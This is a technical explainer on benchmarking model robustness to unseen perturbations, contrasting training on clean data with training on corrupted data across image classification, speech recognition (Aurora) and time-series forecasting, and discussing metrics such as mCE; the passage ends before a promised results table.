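# Measuring robustness to unseen perturbations: training on clean data only versus training on corrupted data

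## What is measured and how the two protocols differ

Robustness is a machine learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when its input changes in ways that should not matter. For example, an image classifier may have to name objects in fog even though its training set contains no photographs of fog. This is common because foggy images are hard to collect. In *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*, Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues (2019) estimate that thick fog occurs in 0.01% of typical driving in North America. They drove 10,000 km through northern Europe to record bad weather and collected about 1,000 labelled frames of dense fog, compared with 5,500 of clear weather. There were too few foggy frames to train on, so they trained their object detector on the clear frames and kept the foggy ones for testing.

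If fog can be simulated, a model can also be trained on it. In *Effects of Image Degradations to CNN-based Image Classification*, Pei, Huang and colleagues (2018) added synthetic haze at six strengths to Caltech-256, a set of about 30,000 photographs in 257 classes. When they trained a standard network, VGGNet-16, on the clear photographs alone, it classified 81.0% of clear test photographs correctly and 33.0% of those in the heaviest haze. When they trained it on both clear and hazed copies, it scored 79.7% on clear photographs and 69.2% in the heaviest haze. Both heaviest-haze scores are sound measurements of the same architecture, but the second is about twice the first because the training data included haze.

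The two protocols, or fixed procedures for training and testing, differ in their training data. In one, researchers train on clean data only and test on perturbations kept out of training. In the other, they add corrupted examples to the training set and test on the same perturbations or different ones.

### Perturbation, corruption, severity, clean data

A perturbation is any change to an input that leaves the correct answer the same, such as noise, blur, fog or, for a robot, a cluttered table. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) uses the word more narrowly, for subtle changes under which a model's answer should stay stable. A corruption is a perturbation that a fixed procedure produces at an adjustable strength, called the severity. One example is Gaussian noise at severity 3.

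Fog severity values are less comparable across studies than they look. The usual formula for synthetic fog computes each pixel as I = tJ + (1 − t)A, where J is the clear pixel, A is the brightness of the fog, and t = e^(−βd) is the share of light that survives the distance d to the camera. A larger β means thicker fog. Pei and colleagues used β from 1.5 to 5.0 on normalised distances. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026), which studies the detection of drones from the ground, used β from 0.05 to 0.14 on an artificial depth pattern that thickens the fog towards the centre of the image, and these values cannot be converted to the scale Pei and colleagues used.

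Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, instead measured fog severity by visibility range, V = 3.912/β, the distance in metres at which a black object keeps 2% of its contrast. On this scale, all five fog severities of ImageNet-C, a widely used set of corrupted test photographs, fall between 55 and 110 m. Five small vision-language models (models that answer questions about images) stayed within five percentage points of their clean accuracy in that range. Their accuracy fell halfway to chance only at 12 to 16 m. These distances are approximate because they rely on estimated depths. Even so, calling a model "robust to fog" means little under either protocol without giving the range of severities tested.

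Clean data are data to which the benchmark's designers have added no perturbation, though they may still contain some natural fog. A perturbation is seen if the data the model learned from contained it in any form, at any severity and at any stage, and unseen otherwise.

Training on clean data does not guarantee that the test perturbations are unseen. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, easily found images resembling the blur, noise and weather of ImageNet-C in LAION-400M, a very large set of web images. In robotics, pretraining can also expose a model to the test perturbations. *GreenWAM* (2026), which presents a general model for robot control, notes that the leaderboard of the simulated benchmark RoboTwin 2.0 fixes the last stage of training at 50 clean demonstrations per task but does not restrict pretraining. The pretraining data for two entries included the benchmark's randomised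 scenes.

### One notation for three conditions

A learner is an architecture together with a training procedure, before it has met any data. Write S(T, U) for the score of a learner that trains on clean data plus a set T of perturbations and then takes a test with a set U of perturbations. For a classifier,

S(T, U) = average over u in U of P( f_T(u(x)) = y ),

where f_T is the model that comes out of training, x is a clean test input, y is its correct label, u(x) is the perturbed input, and P is the share of test examples on which the model answers correctly. The symbol ∅ stands for the empty set, so S(∅, ∅) is the familiar clean accuracy and S(T, ∅) is the score on clean test data after training with T. The members of T and U are kinds of perturbation. Light fog and heavy fog count as one member.

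In the clean-only protocol, T is empty and the score is S(∅, U). For example, *RECAP* (2026), a study of handwritten digits, trains every model on clean digits alone and uses 75 corrupted sets (15 corruptions at five severities) only for testing. In matched training, T includes every perturbation in U. In held-out mixed training, T is not empty but shares no perturbation with U. One experiment can produce both matched and held-out scores. *RESBev* (2026), a study of bird's-eye-view perception in driving systems, uses five disturbances in training, including fog, and reports results on those five and on five more that never occur in training, including snow and noise.

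The scores below are invented. They show one learner under the three conditions, with fog as the test perturbation.

| Training | T | Clean test, S(T, ∅) | Fog test, S(T, {fog}) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | ∅ | 90 | 50 |
| Matched | {fog} | 88 | 80 |
| Held-out mixed | {noise, blur} | 89 | 58 |

Fog lowers the accuracy of the model trained only on clean images by 40 points. Training on foggy images recovers 30 of those points but lowers accuracy on clear images by two. Training on noise and blur instead of fog recovers eight points, which is the part of the benefit that carries over to a perturbation absent from the training data.

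### Why these are different quantities

The 50 and the 80 come from two different models, f_∅ and f_{fog}, so they are not a pessimistic and an optimistic estimate of the learner's robustness. Two estimates of one quantity would converge as the test set grew. Testing on a million foggy images would make both numbers more precise, but the gap between them would remain.

The clean-only score measures how much robustness comes from the learner and the clean data alone. The matched score measures how well the learner does after training on examples of the perturbation, which is closer to ordinary generalisation from training images to test images. *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (2026) varies the corruption levels of the training and test sets separately, and finds that the best training level is roughly the test level. The paper attributes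 this to the model having to generalise only within one distribution, which is more likely to succeed than generalising to another.

Pei and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained on one haze level at a time. The best training level was usually the test level itself. The exception was the heaviest haze, where training one level lower scored slightly higher, at 68.1% against 67.8%. Training on only the lightest haze scored 55.1% on the heaviest, compared with 33.0% for training on clear images. Whether a perturbation has been seen is therefore partly a matter of degree, although the notation is binary.

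Matched training can also help check the test itself. A low score after clean-only training may mean either that the model is not robust or that the perturbation has destroyed the information it needs. Li and colleagues trained a large image model on the distortions in their own benchmark. Its accuracy on one of them, which rebuilds a photograph from small tiles of other pictures, rose from 45.2% to 80.6%. They take this as evidence that enough signal survives the distortion, but explicitly do not recommend such training as a way to achieve robustness.

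Held-out mixed training measures how well robustness carries over from the training corruptions, T, to unseen ones, and the result depends heavily on what T contains. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) tested several models on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small corrupted photographs. A model trained on clean images reached 90.0% accuracy on foggy images. Adding Gaussian noise to the training images lowered this to 71.9%. Training on all the other corruptions they could generate gave 90.6%, hardly better than training on clean images.

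Training on noise with the same frequency statistics as the fog corruption cut accuracy in the most severe fog from 74.3% to 46.3%. S(T, U) can therefore be lower than S(∅, U), and a held-out score can't be interpreted without a list of what was in T.

*A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) defines corruption robustness slightly differently, for a classifier whose training distribution contains none of the test corruptions. By this definition, a held-out mixed score measures corruption robustness but a matched score does not. Hendrycks and Dietterich similarly discourage training on the test corruptions, since it would lead researchers to overestimate robustness, but they allow training with other distortions such as uniform noise.

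There is less reason to exclude matched scores when an engineer knows what conditions the system will face. Birkental and colleagues trained the same drone detector twice with identical settings, once on clear images and once on both clear and foggy ones. The second detector did better at all ten fog levels, by up to 0.320 in mean average precision (a detection score between 0 and 1), but its clear-sky accuracy was 9.1% lower. These figures are relevant to an airport with frequent fog, but they don't show how well either detector would work in snow.

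Speech researchers have long reported results for both kinds of training, for example on the Aurora benchmarks, and robotics researchers have begun to do the same. *PerturBot* (2026) reports results on RoboTwin 2.0 for policies, which are models that turn a robot's observations into actions. The policies are trained on demonstrations from both clean and randomised scenes under the "Full" protocol, and from clean scenes only under "Clean2Random". Both protocols test on clean and randomised trials. After clean-only training, the success rate can be much lower in randomised trials. The *GreenWAM* policy, for example, succeeds in 86.98% of clean trials and 48.10% of randomised ones.

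### Data augmentation

Data augmentation means altering training examples to make the model less sensitive to the alteration. Cropping and mirroring photographs are standard examples. Augmentation is so common in image recognition that T is rarely strictly empty, even when a paper describes its training data as clean. Hendrycks and Dietterich permit cropping and mirroring, but acknowledge that cropping overlaps with translation, one of the changes in their tests.

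If the designers of a model know the test corruptions, they can apply them as augmentations, which amounts to matched training. Researchers usually guard against this by removing the test corruptions from the list of augmentations. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, argue that this may not be enough. They trained several models on small photographs, each with augmentations of a single type, and tested all of them on motion blur, which none of the augmentations contained. Models trained with geometric changes, such as shifts, clearly beat the model trained on clean images, while those trained with colour changes did no better than it. The augmentation procedure overlays several altered copies of an image, and overlaid copies that are slightly shifted look much like a blurred photograph.

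T and U therefore had no names in common, but the model had in effect trained on something close to the test. The same doubt applies to some more impressive results. Yin and colleagues removed the brightness and contrast operations from AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations, because both occur in the benchmark. Accuracy on the contrast corruption still rose from 82% to 95%. The gain could reflect general tolerance to corruption, or one of the remaining operations could resemble a change of contrast, and we can't tell which from the names alone. It is safest to count every augmentation as a member of T and to reserve S(∅, U) for models trained without any.

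### Random corruptions, adversarial perturbations and wrong labels

Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021) call robustness an overloaded term in *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, and two of its other meanings are easy to confuse with the one used here. The two protocols are compared on random corruptions, such as fog, which arise independently of the model. The score is an average over such corruptions, as in the formula for S(T, U).

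An adversarial perturbation is a change computed to make a particular model fail. The relevant score is the worst case, which Hendrycks and Dietterich write as the minimum of P( f(x + δ) = y ) over all changes δ smaller than some budget b. In most attacks, the attacker searches for a new δ for each image.

Success on one measure does not ensure success on the other. Yin and colleagues found that a model trained on adversarial examples had higher average accuracy than an ordinary model over the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C (81.0% against 77.3%), but lower accuracy in fog (72.6% against 90.0%). Some benchmarks mix the two kinds of disturbance. The training disturbances in *RESBev* include fog and two adversarial attacks, so an average over all of them measures neither typical nor worst-case performance.

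Label noise means that some training labels are wrong, as when a clear image of a dog is labeled "cat". Corrupting the inputs does not by itself create label noise. Researchers who add synthetic fog to a photograph keep its original label, which is why Birkental and colleagues could use the same hand-drawn boxes around their drones at every fog level. Real foggy photographs have to be labeled after they are taken, so the fog may cause labeling errors.

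Corrupted inputs and wrong labels can occur together, and *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) deliberately combines them by using corrupted inputs to generate wrong labels. Many methods for filtering out wrong labels rely on mislabelled examples being harder for a network to fit. The paper finds that when the wrong label is a plausible reading of the corrupted image, mislabelled examples are as easy to fit as correctly labelled ones, so these methods can't use difficulty of fitting to tell them apart.

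## Training on clean data only and testing on held-out perturbations

The clean-only protocol usually follows the example of ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich built by corrupting photographs from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. They used only photographs outside ImageNet's training set.

### The rules of ImageNet-C

The corruptions fall into four families:

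- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 types comes at five severities, so each test photograph has 75 corrupted versions. The corruptions also vary randomly within a severity, so each photograph has its own pattern of fog. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved all the images as lightly compressed JPEGs. The types are therefore not perfectly separate, since a photograph in the Gaussian noise set also has mild JPEG compression.

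An ImageNet-C score does not always come from a model trained only on clean data, because the published rules let researchers train on ImageNet and any other training set they like. Researchers should state whether they trained on the test corruptions, which the paper discourages but does not forbid. An earlier version, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), ruled out training on any of the 75 corruptions.

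Even if developers keep corrupted images out of training, they can fit a model to the test indirectly by comparing scores on the test corruptions when they make other choices, such as how long to train. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore supply four extra corruptions for validation, one per family: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and changes in colour saturation. Developers can tune on these and leave the other 15 for the final test. The 2018 version also allowed training on the extra corruptions, but training on speckle noise exposes a model to something close to Gaussian noise, which is in the final test.

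The 2018 version also includes a warning that results from applying the same corruptions to 32 × 32 pixel images did not predict robustness on larger images. Researchers still often report results on CIFAR-10-C, which has images of that size, but these results are weak evidence about robustness on full-size photographs.

### Corruption error and relative corruption error

Some corruptions are much harder than others. To make them comparable, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors on each one by those of AlexNet, a deep network from 2012. They note that any other baseline would work.

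Let E(s, c) be the model's error rate on corruption c at severity s, and E(clean) its error rate on clean photographs. A(s, c) and A(clean) are the same quantities for AlexNet. The corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [A(1, c) + … + A(5, c)].

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of CE(c) over the 15 corruptions. The relative corruption error replaces each error rate with its increase over the clean error rate:

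Relative CE(c) = [(E(1, c) − E(clean)) + … + (E(5, c) − E(clean))] / [(A(1, c) − A(clean)) + … + (A(5, c) − A(clean))].

The relative mCE is the average of the relative corruption error over the 15 corruptions. Researchers usually report both mCE and relative mCE as percentages, where AlexNet scores 100% by construction and lower is better. The original paper prints the relative formula without the inner brackets, so it can look as if the clean error is subtracted only once. To reproduce the published scores, one has to subtract it at every severity.

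Dividing by AlexNet's error also gives some corruptions more weight than others. AlexNet's average error is 56.5% under brightness changes and 92.3% under impulse noise, so an extra percentage point of error adds about 1.6 times as much to the mCE under brightness changes as under impulse noise. The imbalance is larger in the relative measure, which divides by the increase over AlexNet's clean error of 43.5%. That increase is 13.0 points for brightness changes and 48.8 for impulse noise, so an extra point under brightness changes counts almost four times as much.

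The two averages can rank models differently. The error rates below are invented. They cover only two corruptions, to keep the arithmetic short, and each is already averaged over the five severities.

| | Clean error | Noise error | Brightness error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40 | 90 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| Model A | 20 | 72 | 36 | 70 | 92 |
| Model B | 35 | 81 | 45 | 82.5 | 71 |

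Model A's corruption errors are 72/90 = 80% and 36/60 = 60%, which average 70%. Its relative corruption errors are (72 − 20)/(90 − 40) = 104% and (36 − 20)/(60 − 40) = 80%, which average 92%. Model B's corruption errors are 90% and 75%, which average 82.5%, and its relative corruption errors are 92% and 50%, which average 71%. Lower is better on both measures, so model A does better than model B on mCE but worse on relative mCE.

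The mCE measures how often a model makes mistakes on corrupted images, relative to a baseline. Of these two models, A is the better one to deploy because it makes fewer mistakes in every column of the table. The relative mCE measures how much accuracy a model loses when images are corrupted. This helps show whether a new design tolerates corruption better or is just more accurate in general. But it favours models that have little accuracy to lose. For example, a model that gives the same answer to every photograph has a relative mCE of zero.

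The reversal also happens with real models. ResNet-50, a larger version of the image classifier ResNet-18, does better on clean error (23.9% against 30.2%) and mCE (76.7% against 84.7%), but slightly worse on relative mCE (105.0% against 103.9%). From such comparisons, Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the progress from AlexNet to ResNet on corrupted images came mostly from higher accuracy in general, and that robustness itself had barely changed.

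*RECAP*, the 2026 study of handwritten digits, shows how much results can depend on the choice of average. Its classifier feeds a digit into a fixed random network of 1,024 units, records which pairs of units settle at about the same level of activity, and compares this pattern with a stored template for each digit. After training on clean digits only, the classifier had a relative mCE of 34.1%, compared with 52.1% for a simple neural network and 99.9% for ResNet-18. Its clean error was 11.7%, compared with 1.9% for the simple network and 0.9% for ResNet-18. An ordinary linear classifier on the same random network had a relative mCE of 55.0% and a clean error of 6.3%, so the template matching seems to be responsible for both the tolerance to corruption and many of the extra mistakes on clean digits.

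*RECAP* is clearly the most robust of these models by relative mCE, but it doesn't always make the fewest errors on corrupted digits. On pixelated digits, its relative corruption error is 5%, compared with 6% for the simple neural network. Since its clean error is 9.8 points higher, it must misread roughly 8 to 10 percentage points more of the pixelated digits. Under snow, the figures are 36% and 82%, so *RECAP* makes fewer errors than the simple network if snow raises AlexNet's error by more than about 21 points. The study acknowledges that the method trades clean accuracy for robustness and presents it as an option when robustness matters more. It did not test how much the result varies with the random network.

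### Comparing architectures, pretraining and released models

A clean-only score is well suited to comparing how models handle perturbations they weren't trained on. If two architectures are trained on the same clean photographs, a difference between their scores can't come from one having been trained on foggy images. Hendrycks and Dietterich compared ResNet-50 with DenseNet-121, a network whose layers reuse the outputs of many earlier layers. DenseNet-121 has a higher clean error (25.6% against 23.9%) but a lower mCE (73.4% against 76.7%) and a lower relative mCE (92.8% against 105.0%), so general accuracy can't explain its advantage. Size also helped, with the larger DenseNet-161 reaching an mCE of 66.4%.

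The variety of corruptions in a benchmark affects such comparisons. Hendrycks and Dietterich also found that denoising each image before passing it to ResNet-50 raised the mCE from 76.7% to 82.1%. They suggest that the filter removed fine detail from images with little or no noise, and that this cancelled the gains on noisy ones. A benchmark with only noise corruptions might have shown an improvement.

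The protocol can also compare forms of pretraining. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a large image model trained without labels. The paper compares this model with other pretrained models by freezing each one and training a linear classifier on top with ImageNet photographs. Some of the results are below. Lower is better in the last column.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C score |
|---|---|---|
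| PEcore | 89.3 | 22.7 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 30.0 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 19.6 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 24.1 |

The models' clean accuracies are within two points of each other, but their corruption scores range from 19.6 to 30.0, and the models rank in a different order. SigLIP 2 is slightly more accurate than DINOv3 on clean photographs and much worse on corrupted ones. The field has improved considerably since 2019, when ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7%, or an average error of about 61% before dividing by AlexNet's errors. The scores are better evidence of that progress than of robustness to unseen perturbations, because the pretraining sets may have included these perturbations.

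Researchers can also test released models as they are, which is useful when retraining is too expensive or the training data are unavailable. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 released vision-language models this way, with 49 types of perturbation in 133 settings. On MMBench, a set of questions that mostly require looking at the image, a strong reduction in brightness lowered the models' accuracy by 1.6 points on average, while frosted-glass blur at the lowest severity lowered it by 8.1 points. Severity level is therefore a poor guide to difficulty unless one also knows the type of corruption.

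An average over 133 settings can also hide serious failures. Molmo2-8B had the third-lowest average loss of the nine models in the main comparison when adjusted for how much each model relies on the image, but it also had the largest single loss, at 33.9 points. If a product resizes every image before passing it to the model, a failure on resized images matters more than the average.

Some of these tests don't need labels. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) compares released models by how far a perturbation moves each model's internal representation of an image. This can show that a representation is unstable, but measuring whether the answers get worse requires a labelled task.

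The fall in accuracy under corruption equals the share of images a classifier gets right only when they are clean, minus the share it gets right only when they are corrupted. To separate these two shares, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired each image's clean and corrupted results in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*. They tested 44 classifiers on nine types of synthetic corruption and on photographs of the same images shown on a screen or printed.

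One study tested whether synthetic corruptions could predict which images would fail in physical tests. For each classifier, it took the images recognised when clean and ranked them by the probability the classifier assigned to the correct class under synthetic corruption. The fifth with the lowest probabilities contained 67% of the failures on mildly degraded screen photographs and 45% of those on prints. When the images were ranked by the classifier's confidence on the clean image instead, the lowest fifth contained 58% and 36%. Synthetic corruptions therefore give some information about failures under physical changes outside the benchmark, but they leave many unpredicted.

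### ImageNet-C in 2026

ImageNet-C is still a common test for new training methods. For example, *FDSML* (2026), a study of pretraining on data generated from formulas, reports results on ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C. But some researchers no longer follow the original scoring rules, so results reported under the same benchmark name may not be comparable.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) drops the mCE's division by AlexNet's errors. Its public leaderboards rank models by plain accuracy, averaged over corruption types and severities. This average is easier to read than the mCE and doesn't depend on the weaknesses of a network from 2012. An extra percentage point of error counts the same under every corruption.

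Many studies also use only some of the severities. *Later Is Better* (2026) tests methods that speed up image models by discarding or merging parts of the image during processing. It uses severity 5 on a standard subset of 5,000 images, with two newer sets of 10 and 12 corruption types. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out severity 5 of ImageNet-C because corruption at that level often hides the object. The same model would look much more robust with severity 5 left out than at severity 5 alone.

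Letting the model learn during the test departs further from the original rules. *Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models* (2026) starts from models trained on clean ImageNet and continues training them on the corrupted test set. This is reasonable for a system that can adapt while in use, but the test corruptions are then no longer unseen, so the scores should not appear in the same ranking as those of models that stay fixed.

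### How the averaging rule changes a ranking of forecasters

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TS-Fault*, applied the clean-only protocol to time-series forecasting, in which a model predicts future values of a series such as electricity load or weather readings. They fitted 18 forecasters to clean data from six datasets and used three large pretrained forecasters as released. In each test, a forecaster receives 336 past time steps, once clean and once with a simulated fault, and predicts the next 96. The correct answer is the same in both cases.

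Zhao and colleagues use four kinds of fault. Two affect only the readings: a short spike that is also shifted in time, and a group of related variables that stop moving together. The other two change the process behind the readings: a switch to a new trend and rhythm, with readings missing around the switch, and a failing sensor that affects the channels that depend on it. Each fault is placed where forecasters are likely to rely on the data most, so the results apply to badly timed faults, not average ones.

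They then ranked the forecasters by clean error and by robustness, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A rank correlation is 1 if the rankings agree perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The result was −0.544 (p = 0.011), so forecasters that were more accurate on clean data tended to be less robust. Without the three pretrained models, the correlation was −0.509.

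In this ranking, robustness means the median percentage increase in a forecaster's error across the test configurations. Ranking the forecasters by their mean error under faults instead changes the order considerably. The table gives the ranks of six of the 21 forecasters, where 1 is best.

| Forecaster | Clean error | Median percentage rise | Mean error under faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM (pretrained) | 2 | 18 | 20 |
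| iTransformer | 3 | 21 | 11 |
| GRU | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Moirai (pretrained) | 13 | 10 | 19 |
| TCN | 16 | 1 | 3 |
| Naive (repeats the last value) | 21 | 4 | 18 |

The rank correlation between clean error and error under faults is about 0.05, calculated from the published mean errors of all 21 forecasters. Zhao and colleagues warn that choosing a forecaster by its clean error can be worse than choosing at random, but the mean errors support only the weaker conclusion that clean error barely helps.

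The difference has two causes. A percentage rise, like the relative mCE, favours models that were inaccurate to begin with, and the median hides the size of the worst failures. Half of the configurations use faults that affect only the readings, for which the typical rise was at most 18% for every forecaster. The other half use faults that change the underlying process, for which rises often reached thousands of per cent. The median therefore falls near the boundary between the two halves. The naive forecaster still ranks fourth, even though its error typically rises by about 27,400% when the series switches to a new pattern. Zhao and colleagues chose the median because a few extreme configurations dominate the mean. That concern is fair, but neither the median nor the mean summarises such uneven results well.

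The correlation between the clean and faulted rankings was 0.925 and 0.952 for the two faults that affect only the readings, but 0.032 and 0.055 for the two that change the process. The faulted rankings must be based on error under faults, not on the percentage rise in error, because the naive forecaster is the least accurate on clean data but has a typical rise of 0% under both milder faults. Clean error is therefore a good guide to the ranking under faults that barely change the forecasts, but almost no guide when faults change them a lot.

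### What a low score leaves open

If a model trained only on clean data scores low on a held-out perturbation, the score alone doesn't show whether the model is fragile or the test is too hard for any model. *SwordBench* leaves out the highest severity on the judgement that it made the task impossible for many images. A model that scores 10% on such images may be doing as well as any model could.

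Sometimes other models' results on the same benchmark show whether a model failed because it is fragile or because the perturbation made the task impossible. In *TS-Fault*, the mean squared error of GRU, an older type of recurrent network, rises only from 0.68 to 0.78 under faults, while that of TimesFM rises from 0.52 to 163. Since GRU still makes usable forecasts, the faults can't have made forecasting impossible, and TimesFM's errors are a sign of fragility. If every model fails, researchers need a reference model trained on the test condition itself to find out whether the task is still possible.

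As a different check, Saxena and colleagues also ask each question without the image and measure how much of the benefit of seeing it disappears under corruption. Qwen3-VL-4B, for instance, answers 88.4% of the MMBench questions correctly with clean images and about 40% without any. If a corruption lowered its accuracy to 40%, the model would be getting no benefit from the image. The accuracy without images is a useful lower limit for the score, but it doesn't show whether a better model could have used the corrupted image.

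A clean-only score also does not predict how well a model will perform after its developer adds noisy data to the training set. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) took one classifier and trained separate copies further on images with either blur or noise. The copies became more certain of the correct class on corruptions like those they had trained on, but training on blur did not help with noise, and training on noise did not help with blur. All of the copies came from the same model and shared its clean-only score, so that score could not predict which copy would do better on noisy images.

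## Training on corrupted data and testing on seen and unseen perturbations

Speech recognition researchers have run both protocols side by side since about 2000, on a series of benchmarks called Aurora. A working group of ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, developed the benchmarks to compare front ends, the parts of speech recognisers that turn sound into numerical features. The group wanted a front end for mobile phones, which people use in cars, streets and restaurants.

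### Aurora-2

Aurora-2 consists of recordings of English digit strings with recorded noise added. Its severity scale is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels, and a lower SNR means a more severe corruption. At 20 dB the speech has 100 times the energy of the noise, at 0 dB the two are equal, and at −5 dB the noise has about three times the energy of the speech.

The benchmark has two training sets, a clean set with no added noise and a multi-condition set. The multi-condition set has 8,440 utterances, some clean and some with one of four noises: a suburban train, a crowd of voices, a car or an exhibition hall. Test set A uses the same four noises. Test set B uses four others, from a restaurant, a street, an airport and a train station. Test set C uses noises from both groups and also passes the sound through a different filter to simulate another type of telephone.

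ISLRN's catalogue record *AURORA Project Database 2.0* lists the clean training set and the mismatched test noises among the changes from version 1.0. Version 1.0 apparently supported only matched training.

*Model-based compensation of the additive noise for continuous speech recognition* (Segura, de la Torre and colleagues, 2001) reports the accuracy of the standard recogniser after each kind of training. The table converts these figures to word error rates, averaged over SNRs from 0 to 20 dB.

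| Training set | Set A: noises from the multi-condition set | Set B: other noises | Set C: different filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 38.7% | 44.3% | 33.9% |
| Multi-condition | 12.2% | 13.7% | 16.2% |

The top row contains clean-only scores. In the bottom row, set A gives a matched score (12.2%) and set B a held-out mixed score (13.7%). Some of the difference between these two scores must come from the noises themselves rather than their unfamiliarity, because set B is also harder for the recogniser trained without noise. A fairer comparison is the share of errors that noisy training removed, which was 68% on set A and 69% on set B. By this measure, the benefit carried over fully to the unseen noises.

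However, the unseen noises were not very different from the seen ones. Droppo and Acero point out in *Maximum Mutual Information SPLICE Transform for Seen and Unseen Conditions* that the noises in set B come from different sources but have similar long-term spectra, meaning that their energy is distributed similarly across frequencies. Set C involves a different kind of change, and noisy training removed only 52% of the errors there. The clean-trained recogniser did best on set C, which was the noise-trained recogniser's worst set.

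Droppo and Acero also found that further training on the seen noises can harm performance on unseen ones. They started from a larger recogniser, trained on the multi-condition set, with error rates of 7.16% on set A and 7.38% on set B. They added an adjustable correction to the sound features and tuned it over several rounds to improve recognition of the training utterances. With the largest version of the correction, the error on set A fell to 6.37% after three rounds, while the error on set B fell to 7.21% after one round and then rose. After four rounds, no version of the correction still reduced the error on set B, and most increased it.

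The average over all three test sets was lowest after two rounds, at 6.7%. During the first four rounds it mostly followed the large gains on set A, because the changes on set B were much smaller. A researcher who looked only at the average could have missed when set B began to get worse, so matched and held-out scores need to be reported separately.

### Aurora-4

Aurora-4 has a larger vocabulary of 5,000 words and uses sentences read from the *Wall Street Journal*. *Experimental Framework for the Performance Evaluation of Speech Recognition Front-ends* (Hirsch, 2001) describes its design. The clean training set has 7,138 utterances, all recorded with one close-talking microphone. The multi-condition set has the same utterances, half recorded with that microphone and half with various others. In each half, a quarter of the utterances have no added noise. Each of the rest has one of six noises,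 chosen at random and added at a random SNR between 10 and 20 dB.

The test uses 330 utterances, recorded with both the close-talking microphone and a second one. The recordings from each microphone appear once without added noise and once with each of the six noises, which makes 14 test sets. The test SNRs range from 5 to 15 dB, so the noise is on average 5 dB stronger than in training.

Aurora-4 uses the same six noise types for training and testing, so it provides clean-only and matched scores but no score for unseen noise. A recogniser trained on the multi-condition set faces familiar noises at somewhat higher severities. This test is useful to a phone company that knows where its customers make calls, but it gives weaker evidence than Aurora-2's set B about robustness to unanticipated noises.

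### The training mixture

The designer of a noisy training set makes several choices at once. Most of them appear in the quantity that training tries to minimise:

L(f) = a · E[ℓ(f(x), y)] + (1 − a) · Σ w_u · E[ℓ(f(u(x)), y)].

Here ℓ is the loss, which is large when the model's answer is wrong, and E is the average over examples. The share of clean examples is a, and w_u is the weight of corruption u among the corrupted examples. The weights w_u add up to 1, and each severity of a corruption counts as a separate u.

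In the clean-only protocol, a = 1. In Aurora-4's multi-condition set, each of the six noises has a weight of 1/6, spread over the range of SNRs, and a is 1/4 if a new microphone does not count as a perturbation and 1/8 if it does. Two studies that both describe their training as "mixed" can have very different values of a and w_u, and their scores then measure different things.

### Which corruptions

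The corruptions used in training determine whether a test score is matched or held-out, and they can make a comparison between training methods unfair. In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) trained a small image classifier on 19,610 clear pictures of traffic signs in 14 classes and tested it in snow and rain at five severities. Some versions also trained on copies of the pictures with weather added by a generative model. Such a generative model learns what the corruption looks like from corrupted images, so these classifiers had in effect seen the test perturbation. Other versions trained on clear pictures alone, or with AugMix, an augmentation method that blends several altered copies of an image.

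In the heaviest snow, classifiers trained on generated snow scored about 76%, compared with less than 70% for those trained on clear pictures and about 55% for those trained with AugMix. The other classifiers weren't trained on snow, so the results support only the conclusion that training on realistic snow helps in snow. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues conclude more broadly that training with a learned weather model is more robust than the alternatives.

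AugMix had not been trained on rain, and in the heaviest rain it scored 29.7%, about half the 57.9% of the classifier trained only on clear pictures. Yet AugMix is one of the more successful methods on other benchmarks. In *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari, 2026), it lowered the mean error on a corrupted version of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, from 52.6% to 36.9%. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues left out a part of the original method that rewards consistent answers across altered copies of an image, which may explain some of the difference. The images and corruptions also differ. Whatever the reason, success on one set of unseen corruptions did not guarantee even a small benefit on another.

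### The share of clean examples

Noisy training usually lowers accuracy on clean data somewhat, as it did in the haze experiments of Pei and colleagues. Wiemann and colleagues avoided this loss by repeating a cycle of five epochs (passes through the training set) on clean images and one on noisy images, so about a sixth of the training was noisy.

They also limited the effect of the noisy epochs by rescaling each model update in them to a fraction f of the typical update size in the last clean epoch. The table shows error rates in per cent for one network on CIFAR-100, using Gaussian noise. The last column leaves out the noise corruptions, so it measures how well the training carried over to blur, weather and digital corruptions.

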